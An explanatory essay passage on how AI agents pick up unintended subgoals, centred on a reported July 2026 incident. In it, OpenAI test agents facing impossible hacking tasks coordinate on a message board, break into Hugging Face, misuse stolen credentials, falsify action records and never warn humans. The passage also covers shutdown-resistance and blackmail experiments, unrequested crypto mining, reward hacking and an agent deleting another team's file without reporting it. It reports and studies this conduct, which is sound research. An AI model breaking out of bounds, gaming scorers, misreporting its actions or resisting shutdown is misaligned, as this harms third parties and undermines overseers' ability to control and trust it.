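Many of the early messages were questions. Later, most messages shared ideas and results, and the agents developed customs to keep out of each other's way, such as asking others to hold off or vetoing a plan. Wijk and colleagues traced how one of these customs arose. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox that nobody ever used. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, made its own because the main list had become too long. This one received messages, and by the next day other agents were copying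 the idea.

Some agents assigned work to others. One of them had the same task as the founder of the board but a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it then handed out about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had done work that originated with it.

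The board also let agents share what they learned from experiments that could not help the agent running them. An agent could submit its work and arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board, but by then its own run was over. Several agents agreed to such experiments, even though a mistake could make them fail their task. One with a large budget left hesitated, then went ahead after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned.

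The agent that first proposed these experiments was less generous and later backed out of a riskier one. It estimated that the new trick would matter only when the flag alone was not enough, in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and that the experiment might have a more than 20 percent chance of ruining its own result.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested how little it takes to start such a board. Agents began to coordinate on a shared message board when one line in their configuration listed it and no rule forbade messaging. In the comparison condition, the board was still running, but that line listed a read-only store instead. However, none of the 233 agents that held a key ever opened the board, so no keys were passed between agents. A board is of little use if the agents with something to offer have no reason to look at it. In July, most of the agents on the board had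 a strong reason to look, because they were stuck on impossible tasks.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that similar behaviour had already earned rewards. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received the reward.

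OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it cannot catch all of them at this scale. Even a few faulty tasks may strongly affect what an agent learns. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent attempts a task 1,000 times while the intended tool is broken. In 990 attempts it sticks to the tool and fails. In the other ten it looks for a way round the problem, and five of these succeed. Looking for a way round made up only 1 percent of the attempts but earned all of the reward, so training will make it more common. The reward depends only on the result, so a successful break-in earns as much as admirable persistence.

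OpenAI's measurements fit this explanation. Over part of one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents probed their surroundings in unintended ways more and more often. They communicated through improvised channels at a roughly constant rate, but the more serious forms of this communication, such as passing data to each other, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behavior grew out of ordinary teamwork training, in which agents exchange messages through an official tool. The main model had also been in training while the first board existed.

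The curve could be rising because rewards were strengthening the behaviour, or because a more capable model finds more ways to fool the scorer, whatever its rewards. Training a second copy without the faulty tasks could distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. OpenAI has since shut the model down.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the incident, found that agents asked others for help much more often when a line added to their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate when helpful. The researchers call this possibly "crude evidence" that such training encourages unwanted coordination. It is crude because telling a model that it has had some training is very different from training it.

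Rewards in training cannot account for the whole plan. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra points out that no agent had practised the attack on Hugging Face. She thinks training had reinforced some of what went into it, such as eagerness to use a shared board, and the agents combined this with a general ability to plan. Past rewards and planning in words therefore both seem to have contributed to the subgoal.

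The agents pursued a high score even though a test, unlike training, gives no rewards. Cotra's explanation is that developers would discard a model that tried hard only in training, because it would be useless, and keep models whose effort carries over to other settings. Collecting keys carried over to new mazes in much the same way.

### Which agents got involved

The best predictor of involvement was whether a task was unsolved. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

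The 22 percent figure is lower than the designers' estimate that 30 to 40 percent of tasks are impossible. Both could be right, because "impossible" means that nobody can solve the task through the intended flaw, and a scorer that checks only the flag would also accept a solution through some other flaw.

OpenAI varied how much text the agents could use to reason, in some cases allowing far more than its customers can buy. In general, the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and participate in the board. An agent that runs for days has more chances to find a board than one that runs for an hour, and agents with impossible tasks are the ones that keep running. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that longer reasoning makes an agent more willing to cheat.

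However, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined. If there were 20,000 and the tasks were evenly spread among them, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, more than three times the number that used the board. Someone who knew both predictors in advance could have identified which agents to watch, but not which of them would join.

The test's subject may have mattered less than its difficulty. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators found no particular evidence that working on hacking made the agents more inclined to hack, and she mentioned an agent with an impossible biology task that also broke out of its environment. But a hacking task gives an agent a reason to search for software, which led so many of them to Artifactory. Settling the question would require repeating the test with other kinds of impossible task, and nobody can do that now that the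 main model is unavailable.

### Answers, or clues about the scorer

Why attack Hugging Face? According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online and inferred that Hugging Face might host some. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them wanted to find out how the scorer worked. They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason that each one gave:

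| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model could assign only one main reason to each agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records to about 30 percent.

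The timing supports the investigators. For more than two days, the agents had known how to work out their flags, so they did not need to steal them. A flag is only half of a solution, though, and a worked example of the intended attack would have satisfied both of the checks they expected. An agent with a solvable task therefore had good reason to look for one. But many agents were very confident that their task was impossible, which would mean that no such example could exist and that they had no good reason to look for it.

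The two accounts also differ less than they first seem to. Records of earlier attempts might contain both solutions and clues about scoring, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to trick the evaluator. It also covers a longer period, including a day in May when an agent searched Hugging Face for a file it needed. The investigators' account fits the evidence better for the July attack.

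Some agents had no definite reason. The one that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and then helped lead the attack, hoped that other agents' logs might contain something new, and noted that it could "help broader ecosystem". Two thirds of the agents in the table mentioned infrastructure or login details. The thesis of instrumental convergence would predict this interest, because such things are useful for almost any purpose.

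How to prevent a repeat depends on the agent's goal. Keeping solutions off the internet would hinder an agent looking for answers, but it would not stop one trying to find out how its work will be scored.

### What each inquiry could check

The table's classifications may contain errors, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect them carefully. They did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, though the other was responsible for about 95 percent of the agents involved. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, although they saw no sign of this.

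Checks suggested that the transcripts available during the investigators' first two visits covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and traced 93 to the exact action. They estimate that this set covered a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of an action. These falsifications all looked like small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

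The investigators studied little outside 7 to 13 July and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

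The evidence about training therefore comes only from OpenAI, which was investigating itself and searched old transcripts already knowing what to look for. Its graphs show how certain behaviours changed over parts of one training run, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

Neither inquiry could question the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend separating evidence of what an agent did from evidence of why it did it. In this incident, the evidence of what the agents did is strong, but the evidence of why they did it consists mostly of what they wrote, and a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its actions.

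### Agents that held back

At least one agent saw that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious, and refused to join. A second agent had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it on ethical grounds, but it kept using login details it had no right to use.

Refusals like the first were rare. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. The investigators do not report how many of the remaining agents, about 50 at most, refused and how many were busy with something else.

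The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and many of them noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so ignorance of the rules does not explain what they did. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Sometimes the agents restrained each other. While their group was breaking into a company's servers, one agent asked the board for permission to send a researcher a polite email requesting access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent obeyed.

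No agent tried to warn a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that there was nobody to tell. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had full internet access by then and could have sent an email.

### "Rogue", or doing what it was asked

Early headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that "rogue" was right if it meant behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals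 of its own.

Both men were speaking in July, a month before the two reports came out. The evidence since then favours Hobbhahn's view. The agents' instructions ruled out what they did, and many of them wrote that it was not allowed. OpenAI had indeed given them a reason to pursue a passing score, but they were not doing what they were asked when they pursued it by forbidden means.

Woodward is right that nothing in the reports suggests a wish to harm Hugging Face. Most of the agents attacked it as a means to something else. PHASEONE[big] had sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

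It is harder to tell whether passing the test was still the agents' only aim. Some shared discoveries that could not help their own task, and some risked failing it so that others could learn something. They may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or followed a habit from training in teamwork, where helping other agents is usually rewarded. Either would produce the same behaviour, as with the agents that collected useless keys. The agent that backed out of a risky experiment shows that their willingness to help had limits, but they could still have valued the group's success for its own sake, since a goal can compete with other goals.

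### What came as a surprise

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two of the several warnings OpenAI had received. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, even after the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize the board existed or understand why it mattered.

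By July, OpenAI had the information to predict that agents with impossible tasks would probe the storage and leave each other notes. An attack on Hugging Face in particular would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on a published paper, a check that OpenAI had left out, and login details that strangers had left exposed. Still, someone who had read the ExploitGym paper with the agents' situation in mind might have guessed that they would treat the second check as a risk.

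Cotra was surprised even though she studies such risks for a living. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators had expected to find perhaps three models or agents. When they first saw messages about holds and vetoes, they did not know whether these had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. They saw that the projects were real and had made progress only on their third visit, when they could match messages to the agents that had written them. She had also assumed that the agents wanted answer keys, and had not expected them to make sacrifices for each other or to put so much work into falsifying their records.

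These agents also kept their projects going much longer than in earlier cases. The most ambitious cheating METR had previously described involved a single agent and lasted a few hours, while these agents continued for about five days, handing over notes as individual runs ended. Later agents may have continued the work after all of those runs had ended. OpenAI reports that agents broke into its own systems between 13 and 19 July, which is how it discovered the problem, and Cotra infers from OpenAI's report that some of these agents had found the old messages and built on them.

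The agents wrote very little about deceiving people, and Cotra does not find this reassuring. They based their idea of the scorer on what they had read, and she thinks they would probably have made equally ambitious plans to fool humans if they had read that humans check the transcripts.

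## Whether learned subgoals tend towards resources and avoiding shutdown

Fetching a key is useful only where something is locked, but money, computing power and staying switched on are useful almost everywhere. An operator who doesn't know an agent's goal might therefore still guess that it will pursue them. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises this guess, and it fits the interest that OpenAI's agents showed in other people's login details while gaining access to Hugging Face.

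The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for the instrumental convergence thesis in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (quoted in Turner, Smith and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, 2019). Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* lists the usual candidates as preserving oneself, preserving one's desires, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

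One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. In the corridor, fetching the key would have helped the agent from the start, but the learner's values did not begin to favour it until the fifth run. Other researchers doubt the whole idea and argue that people who expect machines to want power are imagining them as human.

### Why staying on usually pays

Suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to a permanent outcome A, or stay on and choose between two other permanent outcomes, B and C. We don't know what it wants, so we draw the three rewards independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so two times in three the agent has to stay on to get the best one. If staying on gave it nine outcomes to choose from, that would be nine times in ten.

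Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E(V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front turns a total over all later steps into a reward per step. In the example, an agent that has shut down gets the reward for A, which averages 1/2, while an agent that has stayed on gets the larger of the rewards for B and C, which averages 2/3.

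The theorem doesn't depend on rewards being random. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 10, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. Shutdown is best in the two assignments that give A the largest reward. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns each of these into an assignment in which staying on is best, so staying on is best at least as often as shutdown. Staying on is also best in the two assignments that give C the largest reward, which makes four of the six.

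The same swapping argument works in much larger worlds. An agent that stays on can usually settle in many different states, but one that is shut down can't go anywhere else. So for any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards make it best to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where most rearrangements make it best not to die straight away, though most look nothing like the game's real score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee from a half to three quarters in a small example. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

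### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the main conclusions to carry over.

It also concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward, so the time taken to reach an outcome doesn't matter. Suppose that B and C take ten steps longer to reach than A, with no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the delay cuts their value to about 35 percent, and shutdown is best in about 77 percent of random draws. With a factor of 0.999, shutdown is best in only 34 percent. An agent that discounts heavily may therefore have little reason to stay on.

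Counting rearrangements treats them all as equally likely, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that avoids the problem. The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about resources than about shutdown. It predicts where optimal agents will end up, not how they will get there, and gaining power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

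I would be wary, above all, of treating shutdown as a single outcome.

An agent may have preferences about what happens after it is shut down. If it could arrange for either of two outcomes to follow its shutdown, the example would have four possible outcomes, and staying on would be best only half the time.

### Which goals converge

Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with random desires would do. Rationality alone would bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. The biases that do exist therefore give only weak support to Bostrom's further conclusion that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

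*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that agents have reason to preserve their desires. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to something it wants.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the theorem from optimal agents to trained ones. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Training then doesn't limit what the learned function rewards in unfamiliar situations, so the swapping argument applies there again. Thorstad objects that trained agents do generalise from training to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The key collectors partly support this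 objection, because they carried behaviour over to the new mazes, although it was the wrong behaviour.

An agent may also have several goals. Avoiding shutdown could help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so we can't predict what the agent will do by considering each goal separately.

A request to shut down can also change what the agent expects. Suppose it thinks that staying on would do 10 units of good and shutting down would do none. If the request convinces it that there is a 2 percent chance that staying on would instead do 1,000 units of harm, staying on is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10, and it should comply. This is a simple version of an argument by Thorstad. The argument works only if the agent cares about the harm and treats the request as evidence of it, and people who worry about shutdown doubt that we can count on either condition.

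### Whether the thesis predicts anything

Arepo (2026), a LessWrong forum writer who disclaims any expertise in the field, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the instrumental convergence thesis may be too vague to have predicted anything. Arepo says people have used the term so unclearly that it may be impossible to define properly, and thinks that even the best interpretation describes the behaviour of real AI systems poorly. Arepo adds that sweeping predictions like this one, made before there was any evidence, have rarely come true. The post criticises the use of the thesis to explain the Hugging Face attack and calls for replacing it with a framework closer to the evidence.

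The complaint about vagueness has some force. Bostrom's version doesn't specify what counts as a "wide range" of goals, or how likely agents are to pursue the means. A supporter can count an agent's resistance to shutdown as confirmation, but can also explain compliance by saying that the agent wanted to obey even more. Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, also considers the thesis too often "amorphous". In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that the classic case relies heavily on AI being able to take over very easily. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the possible gains against the risk of failing.

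But "incoherent" is too strong. The theorem is a precise version of Bostrom's first claim, and anyone can check the smallest case by hand. The second claim can also be tested once we tie it to a particular goal. We would expect an agent that works out how to reach its goal to resist shutdown when shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, and to lose that reason to resist once the task is done. We would also expect it to seek resources mainly when they would help with its current task.

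### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a language-model agent from Alibaba that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' account of building it, reports that during training, the company's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. In one case it opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine, which could have let someone bypass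 the firewall. It also used processors intended for training to mine cryptocurrency.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and says they were neither requested nor required for the tasks. "Instrumental" is hard to reconcile with the rest of this description, because an instrumental action serves a goal, unlike a side effect. Cryptocurrency would not have helped ROME write better code, and mining it took computing power away from training.

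The account of the incident doesn't show a motive for ROME's mining, such as wanting money to buy more computing power. It includes no reasoning in which the agent explains what the mining was for, and no sign that the agent used the proceeds.

There are more ordinary possible explanations. ROME had learned from an enormous amount of code, which may have included mining programs. Many of its tasks came from public software projects, and something in their files could have prompted the behaviour. Rewarding a whole successful run can also reinforce useless actions in it.

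The incident is good evidence that training can produce the sort of behaviour the thesis describes, but weak evidence that the thesis explains that behaviour. A better test would vary whether extra computing power helps with the task and check whether the agent seeks it mainly when it helps.

The developers had not anticipated any of this, and it did not show up in their training measurements. But the firewall was already set up to detect cryptocurrency mining, presumably because human intruders often use other people's servers for it. A security specialist might therefore have predicted the behaviour more easily than someone thinking only about the agent's task.

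### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models resisted shutdown even when instructed not to. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

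According to Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67 percent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2 percent.

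The high rates without an instruction are not very surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that stopping mattered more. Grok 4's 72 percent is harder to excuse, but Thorstad points out that it was one of 13 models and that continuing with the maths could not have caused significant harm.

### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning. They ran each version 1,000 times:

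| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance (percent) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84 |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100 |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini | 100 |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100 |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs makes a true resistance rate above about 0.3 percent unlikely in the same setting, though it doesn't prove that a model will never resist.

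The 7 percent comes from a strict measure that counts a run as a failure even if Gemini only tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as it often did. The other 93 percent is therefore not the share of runs in which it fought shutdown. The clearer instructions set a priority and also told Gemini how to comply, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept shutdown.

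Gemini's chain of thought suggests that it often took the warning for part of a puzzle. It considered this possibility in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply and had no advance instruction, and in 89 percent of those where it failed despite having one. One commenter on the post compared Gemini to someone in an escape room who is told that picking up the key will end the game.

Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but does not rule out a mild preference for staying on. The last version in the table supports this conclusion. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the maths, but these models complied. The testable version of instrumental convergence also predicts this result.

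### What Palisade and Google DeepMind still dispute

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive. They also think it comes largely from a drive to complete tasks, and suggest that current training produces models that "go hard" at them. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the resistance can be explained by ambiguity.

In Palisade's experiments, clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own experiment and found that it worked less well than its researchers' own. Small differences in phrasing evidently matter, which is a problem for operators who can't anticipate every situation.

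Two of Palisade's findings don't fit the ambiguity explanation well. Harder problems made almost no difference to the resistance, but they should have reduced it if suspiciously easy problems had made the models think they were in a puzzle. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's increased the resistance, although developers' instructions normally take priority over users'.

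In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one participant distinguished *narrow* instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would stop the current task, from *general* instrumental convergence, where training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The narrow kind is enough to explain the maths experiments. Another participant replied that this is not very reassuring, because a model that works out in every new session that staying switched on is useful will behave much like one with a permanent drive to preserve itself.

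They disagree partly about what instructions can achieve. If operators can reliably make a general constraint take priority over every task, narrow convergence is manageable. But the instructions that succeeded mentioned shutdown explicitly. Both participants doubted that telling the model to obey the user's intent would have worked in this experiment, one of them because the model couldn't tell what the user intended. An instruction about shutdown also doesn't stop a model from pursuing other useful means that its operators forgot to mention.

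### Other tests, and other reasons to resist

Some experiments are harder to explain by a conflict with a task. Thorstad describes one from 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In Anthropic's wider set of experiments, models sometimes used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, and explicit warnings did not always prevent it. This could reflect a preference for survival, or the models might have been following the plot that the emails seemed to suggest.

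In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that others were present. Bostrom's thesis doesn't obviously predict this, because another model's survival doesn't necessarily help a model with its own task. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may be generally averse to harming other agents.

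Training could also make a model seek power when this serves no sensible plan. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, imagines a model that is very good at hacking but bad at judging whether a hack would help it achieve anything. It might take dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from AI that seeks power rationally. ROME's mining fits Taylor's description at least as well as it fits Bostrom's, and the key collectors were an earlier example of agents that kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful.

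A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Researchers would give a model a goal through further training instead of an instruction, then ask it to shut down before it reached the goal. If the model resisted, the cause could not be a conflict between two instructions. If it also resisted when asked to shut down after reaching the goal, the goal would not explain that resistance.

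## What operators can do to foresee and limit learned subgoals

During training, some of OpenAI's agents were rewarded for getting into systems that were out of bounds. They often did this because the tool they were supposed to use did not work. An operator who fixes such a tool before training starts removes the agent's reason to look for a workaround.

### Repairing tasks and withholding reward

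One easy way to find broken tasks is to list those that no model has solved. In ExploitGym, this would have found the 198 unsolved tasks, including nearly all of those the agents discussed on their message board. But some tasks on such a list may only be very hard, and those are useful. The list would also miss impossible tasks that models have solved by some other route. If the designers are right that at least 30 percent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are impossible, there are at least 71 of these. In training, they would do more harm than unsolved tasks, because an agent could earn a reward for taking the wrong route.

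The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), like OpenAI, has set a model an impossible task by accident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity test that AISI had misconfigured, which made it unsolvable. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

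Operators can also withhold the reward when an agent succeeds by a forbidden route. OpenAI is extending the use of reward models that discourage such behaviour, and is setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run. But a detector of forbidden routes has to catch nearly every case. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at a task with a broken tool, only five succeed, all by going round the tool. If the detector catches four of them, the fifth is the only attempt that earns a reward, so training will strengthen whatever the detector missed. Deciding what to forbid is also hard, because a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut.

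### MONA: rewarding only the plans an overseer understands

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that does not require anyone to detect the bad behaviour. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, value spreads back from later rewards to earlier steps, which is how the key in the corridor became worth fetching. MONA stops this by training the agent to choose the action a that maximises

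r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's approval, a score for how useful the action seems likely to be later on. The overseer has to give this score without seeing how things turn out.

In the corridor, an overseer who knows that the chest is locked would approve of steps towards the key, so the agent would still fetch it. If the corridor also contained the crowbar from the earlier example and the overseer had not noticed it, an ordinary agent would learn to use the crowbar, while the MONA agent would still go to the key. The MONA agent's subgoals are easier to predict because they come from the overseer, but it misses good ideas that the overseer has not thought of.

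One of the test environments is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 for every box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The intended reward, which the agent never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Suppose that the honest route takes 6 steps and the other takes 15 (the step counts are invented):

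| | Reward the agent receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Block the camera, push in both | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | 1 − 1 − 0.15 = −0.15 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. For MONA, the researchers simulated an overseer by calculating what a well-behaved policy would earn from each state onward, which excludes the reward for a second box. A first step along the honest route leaves five steps to go, so it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A step the other way leaves seven, so it scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The agent therefore takes the honest route.

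These two scores differ by only 0.02, so small errors by the overseer could reverse their order. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent did the task less reliably. It could make up for this by also counting the rewards of the next several steps, but if it looked too far ahead, it started blocking the camera again. How far it can safely look ahead depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes, which designers will not usually know outside a toy grid.

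The researchers also tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

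The model trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, so it must have been using that information. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed it and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still left them out.

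In another experiment, the model wrote its own tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on results. In the loan test, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model soon learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The method also does not prevent single-step hacks, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step.

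MONA's main drawback is that it can limit performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent will perform at least as well as the expert. But it would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. For this reason the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. That judgement is harder to defend after July 2026, though MONA might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It would have removed the rewards for some multi-step break-ins during training, but not the agents' general ability to plan.

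### When a learned hack spreads

Rewarding a hack can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, models that learn to trick their reward systems can start to deceive and sabotage. Strictly forbidding the hacks made this worse, possibly because a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break rules in general.

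The remedy is the opposite approach, *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked. A separate 2025 Anthropic study of the technique cites Tan and colleagues, who found that it can prevent misbehaviour from spreading in this way, and Azarbal and colleagues, who found that it can also reduce reward hacking itself. But operators cannot easily tell in advance which instructions will work, and longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

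### Testing how often agents cheat

Before releasing a model, an operator can measure how often it takes a forbidden route. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

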